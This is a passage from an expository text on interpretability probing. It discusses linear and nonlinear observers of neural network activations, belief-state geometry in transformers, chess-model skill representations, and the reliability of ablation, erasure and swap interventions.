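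On the networks with 64 units, neither a linear observer nor one with hidden layers could recover the whole sequence at once. Even a recurrent observer failed unless it received its own previous answers as input. An observer designed to extract one symbol at a time recovered the sequence with 98% accuracy. A researcher who tried only linear and standard multilayer observers could have concluded that the information was missing. The right observer may need a different kind of procedure, so making observers larger isn't enough.

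The activations are a sum in which each symbol at each position contributes a fixed vector, and the intervention relies on this by adding and subtracting vectors. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the network represents the symbols linearly, but they are not linearly accessible. One symbol's contributions at different positions all point in the same direction, so a weighted sum can't distinguish them. Zhang and McCoy's results on similar recurrent networks fit this description.

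Csordás and colleagues found that only the smallest networks relied on magnitude alone. A network with 64 units doesn't have room for 270 well-separated directions, one for each of 30 symbols in nine positions, but it can distinguish 30 directions, one per symbol, at nine scales, one per position. The researchers suspect that large language models might use similar codes because these models also have to fit many features into limited space, but they didn't test any. The code only suits tasks in which the network reads a sequence in order, and its capacity depends on numerical precision, so it can't serve as a general-purpose memory.

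### Ingredients that the observer combines

A nonlinear observer can also succeed by calculating something that the object model never calculated. Othello-GPT is an example of this as well as of a wrongly chosen variable. The nonlinear observers probably worked out each disc's colour from whether it belonged to the current player and which colour that player had.

An observer with one hidden layer couldn't reconstruct the board from the activations of an untrained copy of the model with random weights, so the trained model must have contributed something. But this comparison doesn't show whether the trained model contributed the colour or only the variables from which the observer calculated it.

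Fitting both kinds of observer at every layer is more informative. If a property is nonlinearly readable at one layer and linearly readable a few layers later, the network has probably carried out the missing step itself. Nanda and colleagues report that in Othello-GPT, the nonlinear observer's accuracy on colour rose from 89% after the first layer to 99% near the end, while the linear observer's stayed at about 75%. The model's record of the board improved, but the model never converted it into colours that a linear observer could read.

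In the month questions, by contrast, a nonlinear observer at layer 18 could in principle turn the sum 14 into February. The network itself seems to do this later, since the circle for the answer appears at layers 22 to 25. Checking whether later layers make a property linearly readable also requires comparison with an untrained copy of the network, because random layers can make some properties more linearly readable.

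The number of training examples an observer needs is another clue. Suppose a property is the product of two ingredients, each linearly readable from a layer of 512 units. A linear observer of either ingredient has 513 numbers to learn. An observer that reads the product directly could give a weight to each of the 131,328 products of two units, including squares. It should need far more examples unless a penalty or a small hidden layer restricts it.

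We can therefore plot accuracy against the number of training examples, both for the property and for its suspected ingredients. If the ingredients can be read accurately after few examples but the property needs many more, the observer is probably learning to combine the ingredients. But a property that the network stores in a nonlinear code could also need many examples, so this test is inconclusive without the others.

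Control labels can help if we build them from the same kinds of facts as the real labels. Hewitt and Liang's control task tests whether an observer can memorise. For Othello, a better control would combine whether one square is "mine" with an arbitrary second fact, such as whether some distant square is also "mine". If the nonlinear observer learned these meaningless combinations as easily as colour, its success on colour would be little evidence of how the model represents colour in particular.

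### Sentence trees with and without a kernel

Sentence structure is a harder case because the property belongs to pairs of words. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tried to read the distance between two words in a dependency tree, which is the number of links on the path between them. Their observer learns a matrix $B$ and predicts this distance as

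$$d(h_i,h_j)=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activation vectors of the two words.

Squaring the distances lets them match the number of links between words in a tree. In "the dog barked", "the" is one link from "dog", which is one link from "barked", so "the" and "barked" are two links apart. If $B$ maps the words to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the squared distances are also 1, 1 and 2. This works for any tree by Pythagoras's theorem, as long as each link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Ordinary distances would also fit this short chain if the words lay on a straight line, but they can't fit a tree that branches.

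Hewitt and Manning found that such a matrix exists for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines. People usually call this observer linear because $B$ is a linear map, although squaring makes the prediction quadratic in the activations. A weighted sum of the two words' activations couldn't calculate a distance.

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the method but replaced the linear map with a kernel. A kernel calculates how similar two vectors would be after a transformation into a much larger space, without carrying out the transformation. Their most successful one, the radial basis function, was

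$$\kappa(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. It beat the linear version in all six languages they tested, and they concluded that the model encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly.

That is one possible explanation for the gap, but the kernel could also have assembled part of the tree from simpler information, such as parts of speech. White and colleagues point out that the kernel resembles BERT's attention, which also applies an exponential function to a comparison of two vectors. The kernel observer may therefore come closer than the linear one to what BERT's next layer can read in a single step. The comparison shows that a particular nonlinear observer reads trees better, but finding out why would require the tests above.

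### Chains of linear observers

Allen suggests a chain of linear observers, each working on the outputs of earlier ones, which might explain such gaps. The chain needs a threshold or similar nonlinear function between its steps. Without one, the chain could read only what a single linear observer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

Othello-GPT would be a good model to try this on. One observer would read whether a disc is "mine", and another would read whether black is about to move. Two more would combine these outputs to detect "mine, with black to move" and "yours, with white to move", and a last one would output "black" if either was true. Each step is a weighted sum followed by a threshold.

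If the observer of whose turn it is made no mistakes, the chain would match the 99.6% accuracy of the observer of "mine" and "yours", slightly better than the 98.7% that Nanda and colleagues report for the nonlinear observer of colour. The researcher would then not need a nonlinear code to explain the nonlinear observer's success. If a chain fell well short of the best nonlinear observer, the researcher would have reason to look for missing ingredients or a code like the one in the recurrent networks. But even a perfect chain would describe only one way to calculate colour from the activations, and Othello-GPT may never calculate colour.

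Allen didn't build a chain, and the paper ends with the question of whether one exists for the chess properties. The first links may be hard to find for material advantage. White's lead is a weighted sum of the numbers of pawns, knights and other pieces on each side. If linear observers could read all those numbers accurately, a single linear observer could read the lead too, and would have scored far better than 0.77. A chain for material advantage would therefore have to start from something else, such as whether each side still has its queen.

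## Recovering properties of a whole set or sequence of examples

Most of the properties so far describe a single item, such as one chess position or one word. Researchers also look for quantities that depend on everything the network has read up to some point, such as the line that best fits a list of examples. The Othello board is another, since it depends on every move played.

To train an observer to recover a property of a whole sequence, the researcher calculates the property's value at each position from everything up to that position, pairs it with the activations recorded there, and fits a regression over many sequences. No single token determines this value, so if an observer succeeds by reading one position, attention must have brought in information from earlier positions. But attention in an untrained network also mixes information across positions, and the last few tokens are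 sometimes enough to work out the value. The most useful baselines are therefore an observer trained on the activations of an untrained copy of the network and an observer that receives the recent tokens directly.

### Regression inside a prompt

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained transformers on prompts that each contain a small regression problem. A prompt lists inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, each followed by its label $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, and the network predicts the label of a new input. Every prompt has its own random weight vector $w$, so the network must infer the rule from the examples. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network's own weights stay fixed while it solves a new problem.

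Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, investigated how a transformer does this. Their main network had 16 layers with 512 units each, and its predictions closely matched those of least-squares regression. They then fitted observers for two quantities that a standard regression algorithm would calculate on the way to its answer. If the rows of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt and $y$ lists their labels, these are the moment vector and the least-squares weights:

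$$X^\top y=\sum_i y_ix_i,\qquad w_{\text{OLS}}=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

The second is the ridge regression formula without the penalty, used to fit a linear observer. Suppose the prompt contains the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) with labels 2 and 5. The moment vector is 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (1, 1) = (7, 5), while the weights that reproduce both labels are (2, 3). If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, many weight vectors reproduce the labels, and the target is the shortest of them.

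Each observer takes a weighted average of a layer's activation vectors across all positions, using the same position weights for every prompt, and passes it to a linear layer or a network with a hidden layer. This limits what the observer can calculate by itself. The moment vector requires multiplying each input by its own label before adding up the results, but inputs and labels occupy separate positions in the prompt. With two or more examples, averaging the raw prompt discards the information about which label belongs to which input.

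On problems with four-dimensional inputs, the moment vector and the weights were both hard to read from the input layer but readable deeper in the network. The moment vector became readable at around layer 7 and the weights at around layer 12, the same order in which the formula computes them. The observer with a hidden layer read both more accurately than the linear one did.

As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained another transformer on prompts in which every entry of $w$ was always 1. This network only has to add up the entries of the new input, so it does not need the earlier examples. When they gave it prompts with random weights, the observers made much larger errors. The observers' original success therefore depended on what the network had learned to do. But a network trained to ignore its examples might carry less information about them than an untrained one, so it may be a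 weaker control than an untrained copy.

Akyürek and colleagues conclude that the network encodes both targets nonlinearly. The observer may instead do part of the calculation. With one example, the least-squares weights are the moment vector divided by the squared length of the input, and an observer with a hidden layer could learn to approximate that division. The delay between layers 7 and 12 suggests that the observer couldn't do the whole step from the moment vector to the weights, unless $X^\top X$, which that step also requires, became available late too.

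The network may also never calculate a weight vector. It only has to predict one label, which it could do by comparing the new input with each earlier one and combining their labels based on those comparisons. Akyürek and colleagues found that with fewer examples than dimensions, the network's predictions weren't exactly linear in the new input. In those cases no weight vector fully describes the predictions, even if an observer can recover one.

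Nobody seems to have repeated these observer experiments on a larger model, but two later papers approach the problem without a trained observer. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) studied a small transformer with simplified, linear attention on regression with one variable. In one training run, a single number in the second layer had a correlation of −0.994 with the least-squares prediction across 1,000 new prompts. The negative sign doesn't matter, since the output weight can reverse it. This is very direct storage, but of the prediction for the new input rather than the regression weights.

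*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies a task in which the transformer has to output the weight vector. Such a network must calculate the weights, so studying it doesn't show whether a network that only predicts labels also calculates them. It therefore remains unclear whether the 2022 transformer had a nonlinear code for the weights or only the information needed to calculate them.

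### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov process moves between states that can't be observed directly and emits a token at each step. Someone who knows the rules of the process can use the tokens to work out how likely each state is, and these probabilities are called a belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that a transformer trained on the tokens would represent the belief state, because the belief state summarises everything in the past that helps to predict the future.

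Their main example, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. If $\eta$ is the belief before the token, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after it is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf 1$, a column of ones, adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to 1. The numbers for Mess3 follow a simple rule. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits A with probability 0.85 if it is now in the first state, and 0.075 otherwise. The matrix for A is therefore the product

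$$T^{(A)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.05&0.05\\0.05&0.9&0.05\\0.05&0.05&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.85&0&0\\0&0.075&0\\0&0&0.075\end{pmatrix}.$$

Before the first token, each state has a probability of one third. Multiplying this belief by the matrix gives a third of each column's total, or (0.283, 0.025, 0.025). These numbers add up to 0.333, the probability of seeing an A. Dividing them by that sum gives the new belief, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

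If the next token is B, the same calculation with B's matrix gives about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If the tokens arrive in the opposite order, the first two probabilities swap and the belief is (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so an observer can't recover the belief from token counts alone. Each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state, and the beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal inside it.

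Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers of 64 units to predict the next token. They then ran every possible sequence through it, up to its limit of ten tokens, and fitted a linear regression from the last layer's activations to the three probabilities. The observer's outputs reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or 0.0003 after the network's final rescaling of the activations. An error of 0.0004 corresponds to a typical distance of 0.02. For comparison, the belief after a single A is 0.63 from the centre of the triangle.

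The pattern emerged gradually during training. An observer fitted to 20% of the data had a similar error on the remaining 80%. When the researchers randomly reassigned the beliefs to different sequences, the observer placed every point near the centre. This control was easy to pass because the observer had only 65 adjustable numbers per probability to fit tens of thousands of sequences.

Mess3 is a weak test of whether the network represents more than its next prediction. From the matrices, the probability that the next token is A works out as

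$$P(\text{next is A})=0.114+0.659\,\eta_1,$$

where $\eta_1$ is the probability of the first state, and the other two tokens follow the same pattern. Anyone who knows the three token probabilities can therefore recover the belief with a weighted sum. The result isn't entirely trivial, because a transformer's output layer reads the logarithms of these probabilities linearly, and not the probabilities themselves.

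Shai and colleagues' second process, RRXOR, emits two random bits, then their exclusive-or, and repeats. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next token. The distances between beliefs as read by the observer matched the distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but matched the distances between the next-token predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The network therefore kept distinctions that it didn't need for its next prediction.

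For RRXOR, however, the linear observer succeeded only when it received the activations of all layers at once. Shai and colleagues suggest that the last layer can drop distinctions that the next prediction doesn't need. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The task therefore doesn't require a linear code, although training tends to produce one.

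### Untrained networks and the last few tokens

Later experiments extended the result to other networks and processes. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) found nearly identical belief patterns in transformers and three kinds of recurrent network. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes how attention could build these patterns. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a transformer learned to predict two processes that influence each other, and a linear observer recovered the beliefs about each with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992.

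The most serious challenge comes from Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, who trained small two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states and six tokens. The hidden states followed the same rules in every version, but the tokens revealed them with varying clarity. All the transformers came close to the best possible predictions, and linear observers recovered the beliefs well by the usual measure, $R^2$. The table also gives the average KL divergence between the recovered and true beliefs, which is lower for better recovery:

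| How clearly tokens reveal the state | $R^2$, trained network | Divergence, trained | Divergence, untrained copy | Divergence, last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.777 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The untrained copy does about as well as the trained network in every row, and an observer that reads the last four tokens directly does better than both. In a different test, X grouped the activations into four clusters and checked whether movements between clusters followed the true rules of the hidden process. The trained networks did better than the untrained ones on this test, but only when the tokens revealed the state moderately well.

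This seems to conflict with the 2025 paper on several architectures, which found that untrained networks fit the belief patterns poorly. One possible reason is that old tokens stay informative for longer in Mess3, where the hidden state stays the same at 90% of steps. In X's process, the probability of staying in a state is between 25% and 70%, so four tokens may contain most of what an observer needs.

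*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a language model on text whose character depended on a hidden variable with eight states. It used a more specific control, a model that had seen the states just as often but had not learned which state tends to follow which. The control model could still identify the current state after enough text. The main model's $R^2$ was only about 0.08 higher, which the paper attributes to knowledge of how the hidden variable changes.

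### Belief states in large language models

Large language models can also learn to predict a hidden Markov process from a prompt alone. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes, most of them new. They fitted a linear observer to 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions in each sequence and tested it on the other 4,000. The best layer's $R^2$ ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 across models and processes.

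Because nearby positions share recent letters, the researchers repeated the test with continuous blocks of text and with unseen sequences. The results were similar except in some settings of one family of processes.

Balcells and colleagues also checked whether the observer was only reading the next-letter probabilities. For two of their four families, it recovered beliefs better than a linear regression on the true probabilities could. In most models, the same was true for about half the settings of the third family. The comparison can't show a difference for the fourth family, Mess3.

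The possibility that the models use only recent letters is harder to rule out. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a method that remembers only the last three to five letters. A further test used sequences in which each letter depended on at most the previous one. Observers still recovered the beliefs implied by the recent letters surprisingly well in three of the four families. Sequences from the full process gave higher scores in most settings, so the activations seem to contain some information about longer patterns, though much of the main reported $R^2$ may come from short patterns.

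In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models with several prediction methods on 75 hidden Markov processes, and no method matched the models on every process. They also trained a one-layer transformer on a single process. Its attention concentrated on recent tokens, and its output weights closely matched those of the best linear predictor that uses the last eight tokens. This also suggests that a transformer can predict such a process well from a short memory, without updating a belief step by step.

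All these experiments use processes for which researchers can calculate the correct beliefs, which nobody can do for ordinary text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) therefore searched the activations of Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents without specifying a hidden process. The search found 13 candidates, and for three of them, position near a corner was a better predictor than any individual feature. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary because a group of features can form such a shape without representing beliefs.

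### A player's rating in a chess language model

The hidden quantity can also be a fact about the people who produced the data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in 16 million human chess games, written as plain text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The transformers were not given the players' Elo ratings, which measure skill. But weak and strong players choose different moves, so an estimate of skill should help with prediction.

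Karvonen first fitted a linear observer to predict white's rating between turns 25 and 35. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 on an untrained network. Most players had ratings between 1,550 and 1,900, so even a poor observer couldn't be far wrong. Karvonen then switched to distinguishing players below 1,550 from those above 2,050:

| Transformer | Accuracy when trained | Accuracy with random weights |
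|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |

Training therefore adds about 20 percentage points. Leaving out the players in the middle makes the task easier, so the accuracy would be lower on a normal mix of games. The comparison also doesn't show what the observer detects. Strong players make fewer mistakes, but they may also prefer certain openings, so the observer could predict skill largely from a few early moves. Online opponents usually have similar ratings, so the observer may be detecting the general level of the game rather than white's skill.

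Karvonen also applied the observer, which was fitted only to human games, to 4,000 games that began with 20 random moves. It classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. This is some evidence that the observer doesn't depend only on recognising familiar openings, although it might classify any unusual game as low-skill.

Skill was easiest to read at the last layer, while piece positions were easiest to read at layer 6 in the 8-layer network and layer 12 in the 16-layer network. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board and some possible moves while separately estimating skill, and that this estimate influences which move it outputs.

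Adding a skill direction to the activations raised the 16-layer network's win rate against a weak setting of Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% on boards that started with 20 random moves. This direction was the difference between the mean activations for high-skill and low-skill games. A direction taken from the observer's weights worked almost as well in the 16-layer network (42.2%), but less well in the 8-layer one, where the win rate was 24.7%, compared with 31.3% for the difference of means.

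There seems to be no direct replication of the skill observer. Later studies use chess networks that receive a rating as part of their input. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts what a player of a given rating would do. They chose positions in which it blundered at the lowest rating but found the best move at higher ones. Linear observers recovered 172 chess concepts with an average accuracy of about 96%, which hardly changed with the rating. The board was the same at every rating, so it isn't surprising that facts about it remained readable. But the result counts against the idea that Maia-2 plays badly at low ratings because it stops representing these facts.

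Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer to choose the best move. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves on new positions from 14.4% to 82.8%. The new output layer is in effect a linear observer of the best move, so it may have learned some of the chess from its labels. Consistent with this, layers trained for one concept lost much of their advantage on others. However, an output layer trained only on activations from the highest rating also worked at lower ratings, which suggests that much of the information was already in the activations at lower ratings, in a similar form.

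These results fit Karvonen's suggestion that skill affects which move the network selects more than what it represents about the board. The rating may also change how deep in the network the important steps happen. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examined positions in which the network's preferred move was a fork, an attack on two pieces at once. At higher rating settings, the attention layers that most influenced this choice were deeper. This held at all 18 rating steps for forks by pawns, bishops, knights and rooks.

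## Whether the network uses what an observer can read

A network can carry a readable property without using it. An observer's score shows at most what Lee and colleagues call formation. To test use, researchers have to change the property in the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. These tests have their own weaknesses, and researchers who run them must again decide how complex an observer should be.

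### Readable but useless for the task

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on tasks for which a property was useless and checked whether observers could still read it. Each network had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in the MultiNLI dataset, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help a network choose between the three answers. They made two similar selections, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large samples of ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

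The table shows the observers' accuracy on a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing would be right half the time. The network started with either word vectors already trained on other text or random ones, and the observers had a hidden layer of 200 units. The words that gave a property away, such as the main verb for tense, never appeared in both the training and test sentences, so the observers couldn't succeed by memorising them.

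| Property | Trained vectors, property varied | Trained vectors, property constant | Random vectors, property varied | Random vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Holding a property constant made almost no difference. Much of what the observers read came from the network's word vectors, which had been trained on a different task.

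When tense is constant in training, a network isn't rewarded for using it, but it isn't penalised either, so its answers might still change if it were later given the present tense. Ravichander and colleagues' second experiment is stricter. They trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. In one version, they inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. A network whose answers depended on the "c" would make mistakes, yet observers could detect the "c" well above chance, even with only 10 hidden units. Larger observers weren't consistently better.

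Smaller networks did the task equally well, but the "c" was harder to read from their activations. When a network has plenty of units, training puts little pressure on it to discard information the task doesn't require.

### Removing the units an observer favours

The simplest test of use is ablation, which means setting some units to zero and measuring the damage. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues compared this damage with observers' scores in four image classifiers in *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022), a NeurIPS workshop paper. For each image class and layer, they sorted the units into 16 equal groups by how much more they responded to that class than to others, and by how active they were overall. They fitted a linear observer to each group alone. Separately, they set the group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

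The observers did best on units that responded either much more or much less to the class than to other images. Removing the units that responded much less did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class. Among the units that responded much more, removing the most active group did far more damage than removing its neighbours. In one layer of AlexNet, removing that group pushed "bookcase" down nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of classes, while the bird class "junco" never fell more than 60 places in any layer. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, removing other groups also impaired recognition.

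Hayne and colleagues conclude that linear observers work partly because the units they rely on overlap with the ones the network needs. Their results show that how much an observer relies on a unit is a poor guide to the damage from removing it. But setting a unit to zero is a weak test when the unit is already near zero. Suppose a unit is inactive for juncos and active for most other images, and the network uses its inactivity as evidence for a junco. Setting the unit to zero changes nothing when the image shows a junco, and Hayne and colleagues measured the damage only on images of the class in question. Giving the unit the value it has for some other image would be a fairer test.

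The effect of removing a unit also depends on whether accuracy is measured overall or by class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a unit that responds to beds greatly harmed the recognition of bed-related scenes. Because there are 365 categories, this hardly affects overall accuracy. Other units can also make up for a missing one, so a small loss doesn't prove that the network didn't use the unit. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment by Leavitt and Morcos that penalised units during training for responding more strongly to particular classes, and found that networks didn't need such units.

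### Erasing the linearly readable part

An observer usually combines many units, so it makes sense to remove the combination it reads and leave everything else alone. Elazar and colleagues (2021) called this amnesic probing. In the simplest version, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher takes the observer's weights $w$ and removes the part of each activation vector that lies along them:

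$$\tilde h=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The researcher then runs the rest of the network on $\tilde h$ and measures how much worse it does.

One such step may not be enough, as the six film reviews show. Removing the best observer's direction, (1, −1), turns the favourable vectors (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4) into (0.5, 0.5), (2.5, 2.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and leaves the unfavourable ones at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4). A new linear observer can still classify four of the six correctly. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeatedly fitted a new observer to what was left and removed its direction. With only two units, a second step would leave nothing, so it would also erase the length of the review.

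Least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, does less damage. It makes the average activation vector the same for inputs with and without the property, and changes the activations as little as possible in the process. For a yes-or-no property,

$$\tilde h=h-\frac{w\cdot(h-\bar h)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta,$$

where $\bar h$ is the overall average, $\delta$ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and $w$ contains the unpenalised regression weights. The formula uses $w$ to measure the property but makes the change along $\delta$. For the reviews, $w$ is (1, −1) and $\delta$ is (1, 0), so the method subtracts $A-B-\tfrac12$ from unit A. Both groups then have the vectors (0.5, 0), (2.5, 2) and (4.5, 4). Favourability is gone, but both units still track length.

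A linear observer can achieve a lower log loss than guessing if and only if the two groups have different averages. As with the exclusive-or, if both groups have the average $m$, a linear observer's weighted sum averages $w\cdot m+b$ in each, and an observer that gave every input this average value would do at least as well. If the averages differ, least-squares regression finds weights that predict better than a constant, and some logistic regression also achieves a lower log loss than guessing.

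A nonlinear observer may still succeed, because groups with the same average can differ in spread. Suppose a unit outputs −1 or 1 for inputs without the property and −3 or 3 for inputs with it, each equally often. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression can't get a lower log loss than it would by predicting the same probability for every input. An observer that squares the activation gets 1 for inputs without the property and 9 for inputs with it, so it can separate them perfectly. If half the inputs have the property, a cutoff at 2 on the original activation is still right 75% of the time, because equal averages don't rule out accuracy above chance.

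The network's next layer could do the same. The outputs of two units, ReLU$(h-2)$ and ReLU$(-h-2)$, would add up to 1 for inputs with the property and 0 for the rest. So if erasing a property linearly leaves the network's output unchanged, the network may still be using the property in a nonlinear form. It may also have another copy, for example at a different position in the text. If the output gets worse, the researcher still has to check that removing the same number of random directions doesn't do as much harm.

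### Adding or swapping a direction

Researchers can also replace a property's value instead of removing it. In a swap, they run the network on two inputs that differ in the property and move the part that the observer reads from one to the other:

$$\tilde h_2=h_2+\frac{w\cdot(h_1-h_2)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

Alternatively, they add a fixed vector to the activations, which researchers call steering.

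Suppose a language model has to fill the gap in "The boy with the keys ___ the door", and we swap in the grammatical number from a sentence about boys. To pass the test, the swap should make the model prefer "lock" to "locks", as it would for a plural subject, while still choosing a verb that suits a door. A swap from another sentence with a singular subject should have little effect, and so should an equally large change in a random direction. The plural swap should also change the activations by no more than the natural difference between singular and plural. The Othello edits passed a demanding version of this test, in which the altered board determined exactly which moves should become legal. The Toto swap failed because it changed the observer's prediction without changing the forecast to match.

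The best direction for reading a property is often a poor one for changing it. Adding the observer's weights, (1, −1), to the unfavourable review (2, 2) gives (3, 1), which doesn't match any review in the example. Adding the difference of means, (1, 0), gives (3, 2), the vector of a favourable review of the same length. According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues separate the claim that an observer can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can modify it. Park and colleagues showed that the directions for measuring and modifying a concept correspond under a suitable definition of distance, but their proof covers only the last layer.

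Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention, such as a swap, may produce the expected behaviour through an unintended pathway. Suppose unit C is 1 when a property is present and 0 otherwise, but the next layer ignores it. Unit D is 0 for every real input, but the next layer would change its answer if D became active. Swapping in the value along the direction (1, 1) from an input with the property moves an input without it from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). This activates D and changes the answer, even though D never carried the property and the network never used C. An observer with a penalty on its weights would ignore D, but a method that chooses directions by their effect on the output could easily pick (1, 1).

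### How reliable the interventions are

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, checked whether interventions change what they are meant to change. They used the transformer BERT and sentences like the one about the boy and the keys. The interventions were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and leave alone the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). After each intervention, two further observers, trained on separate sentences, read both numbers from the altered activations.

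Completeness measures how far the target changed. For a swap, it is the probability that the further observer gives to the new value. For an erasure, the observer should be left undecided, so if it gives "singular" the probability $p$, completeness is $1-2|p-\tfrac12|$. The other measure is how well the intervention preserves the second property. If the observer's probability for "plural" goes from $q$ to $q'$, this is

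$$1-\frac{|q'-q|}{\max(q,\,1-q)}.$$

Canby and colleagues call this measure selectivity, but it is unrelated to the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang define with control tasks, so the table below uses the name preservation. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and preservation, so it is low if either is low. For example, an intervention that does nothing preserves everything but has low completeness, and therefore low reliability.

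The table shows each method at its most reliable setting in BERT's final layer. The gradient methods adjust the activations until an observer with a hidden layer reads the new value. AlterRep moves the activations across the decision boundaries of several linear observers. INLP, the method behind amnesic probing, erases what those observers read.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
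|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, replaces | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient, replaces | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient, replaces | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient, replaces | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable in every layer. The gradient methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent the subject's number more linearly in its later layers, though they say their results neither confirm nor refute the idea that networks represent most features linearly. Where a linear intervention is enough, they expect a more powerful one to cause needless damage. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) similarly argues that after a powerful intervention, it is hard to tell whether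 the output changed because of the target property or because of the damage.

The low scores for erasure are not conclusive. Every English subject is singular or plural, so the further observers were never trained on activations without a number. An observer that confidently predicted "singular" for every erased vector would give a completeness of 0, even if no information about number were left. Canby and colleagues accept that the scores may be low because erased activations are unfamiliar to the observers, and they regard this unfamiliarity as a problem with the idea of erasing a property.

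They also found that more reliable interventions had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. BERT normally picks the right form 98.6% of the time, but under most settings AlterRep made it almost always pick the wrong one. This is strong evidence that BERT's output depends on the direction AlterRep changes, though a linear direction would be expected to matter in the final layer, which feeds directly into the output. Erasure had a smaller effect partly because BERT would still be right about half the time with no information about number, whereas a perfect swap would make it wrong every time.

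The trade-off may depend on the methods Canby and colleagues had available. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested a new method, HDMI, on Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M using the same measures. It reports perfect completeness and better reliability than AlterRep and two of the gradient methods on all but one set of sentences.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

A researcher could try to avoid these problems by testing a whole algorithm instead of a single property. In causal abstraction, the researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether two inputs are equal. The researcher swaps that variable's value between two runs of the algorithm and notes the new output, then swaps the corresponding part of the network's activations and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's.

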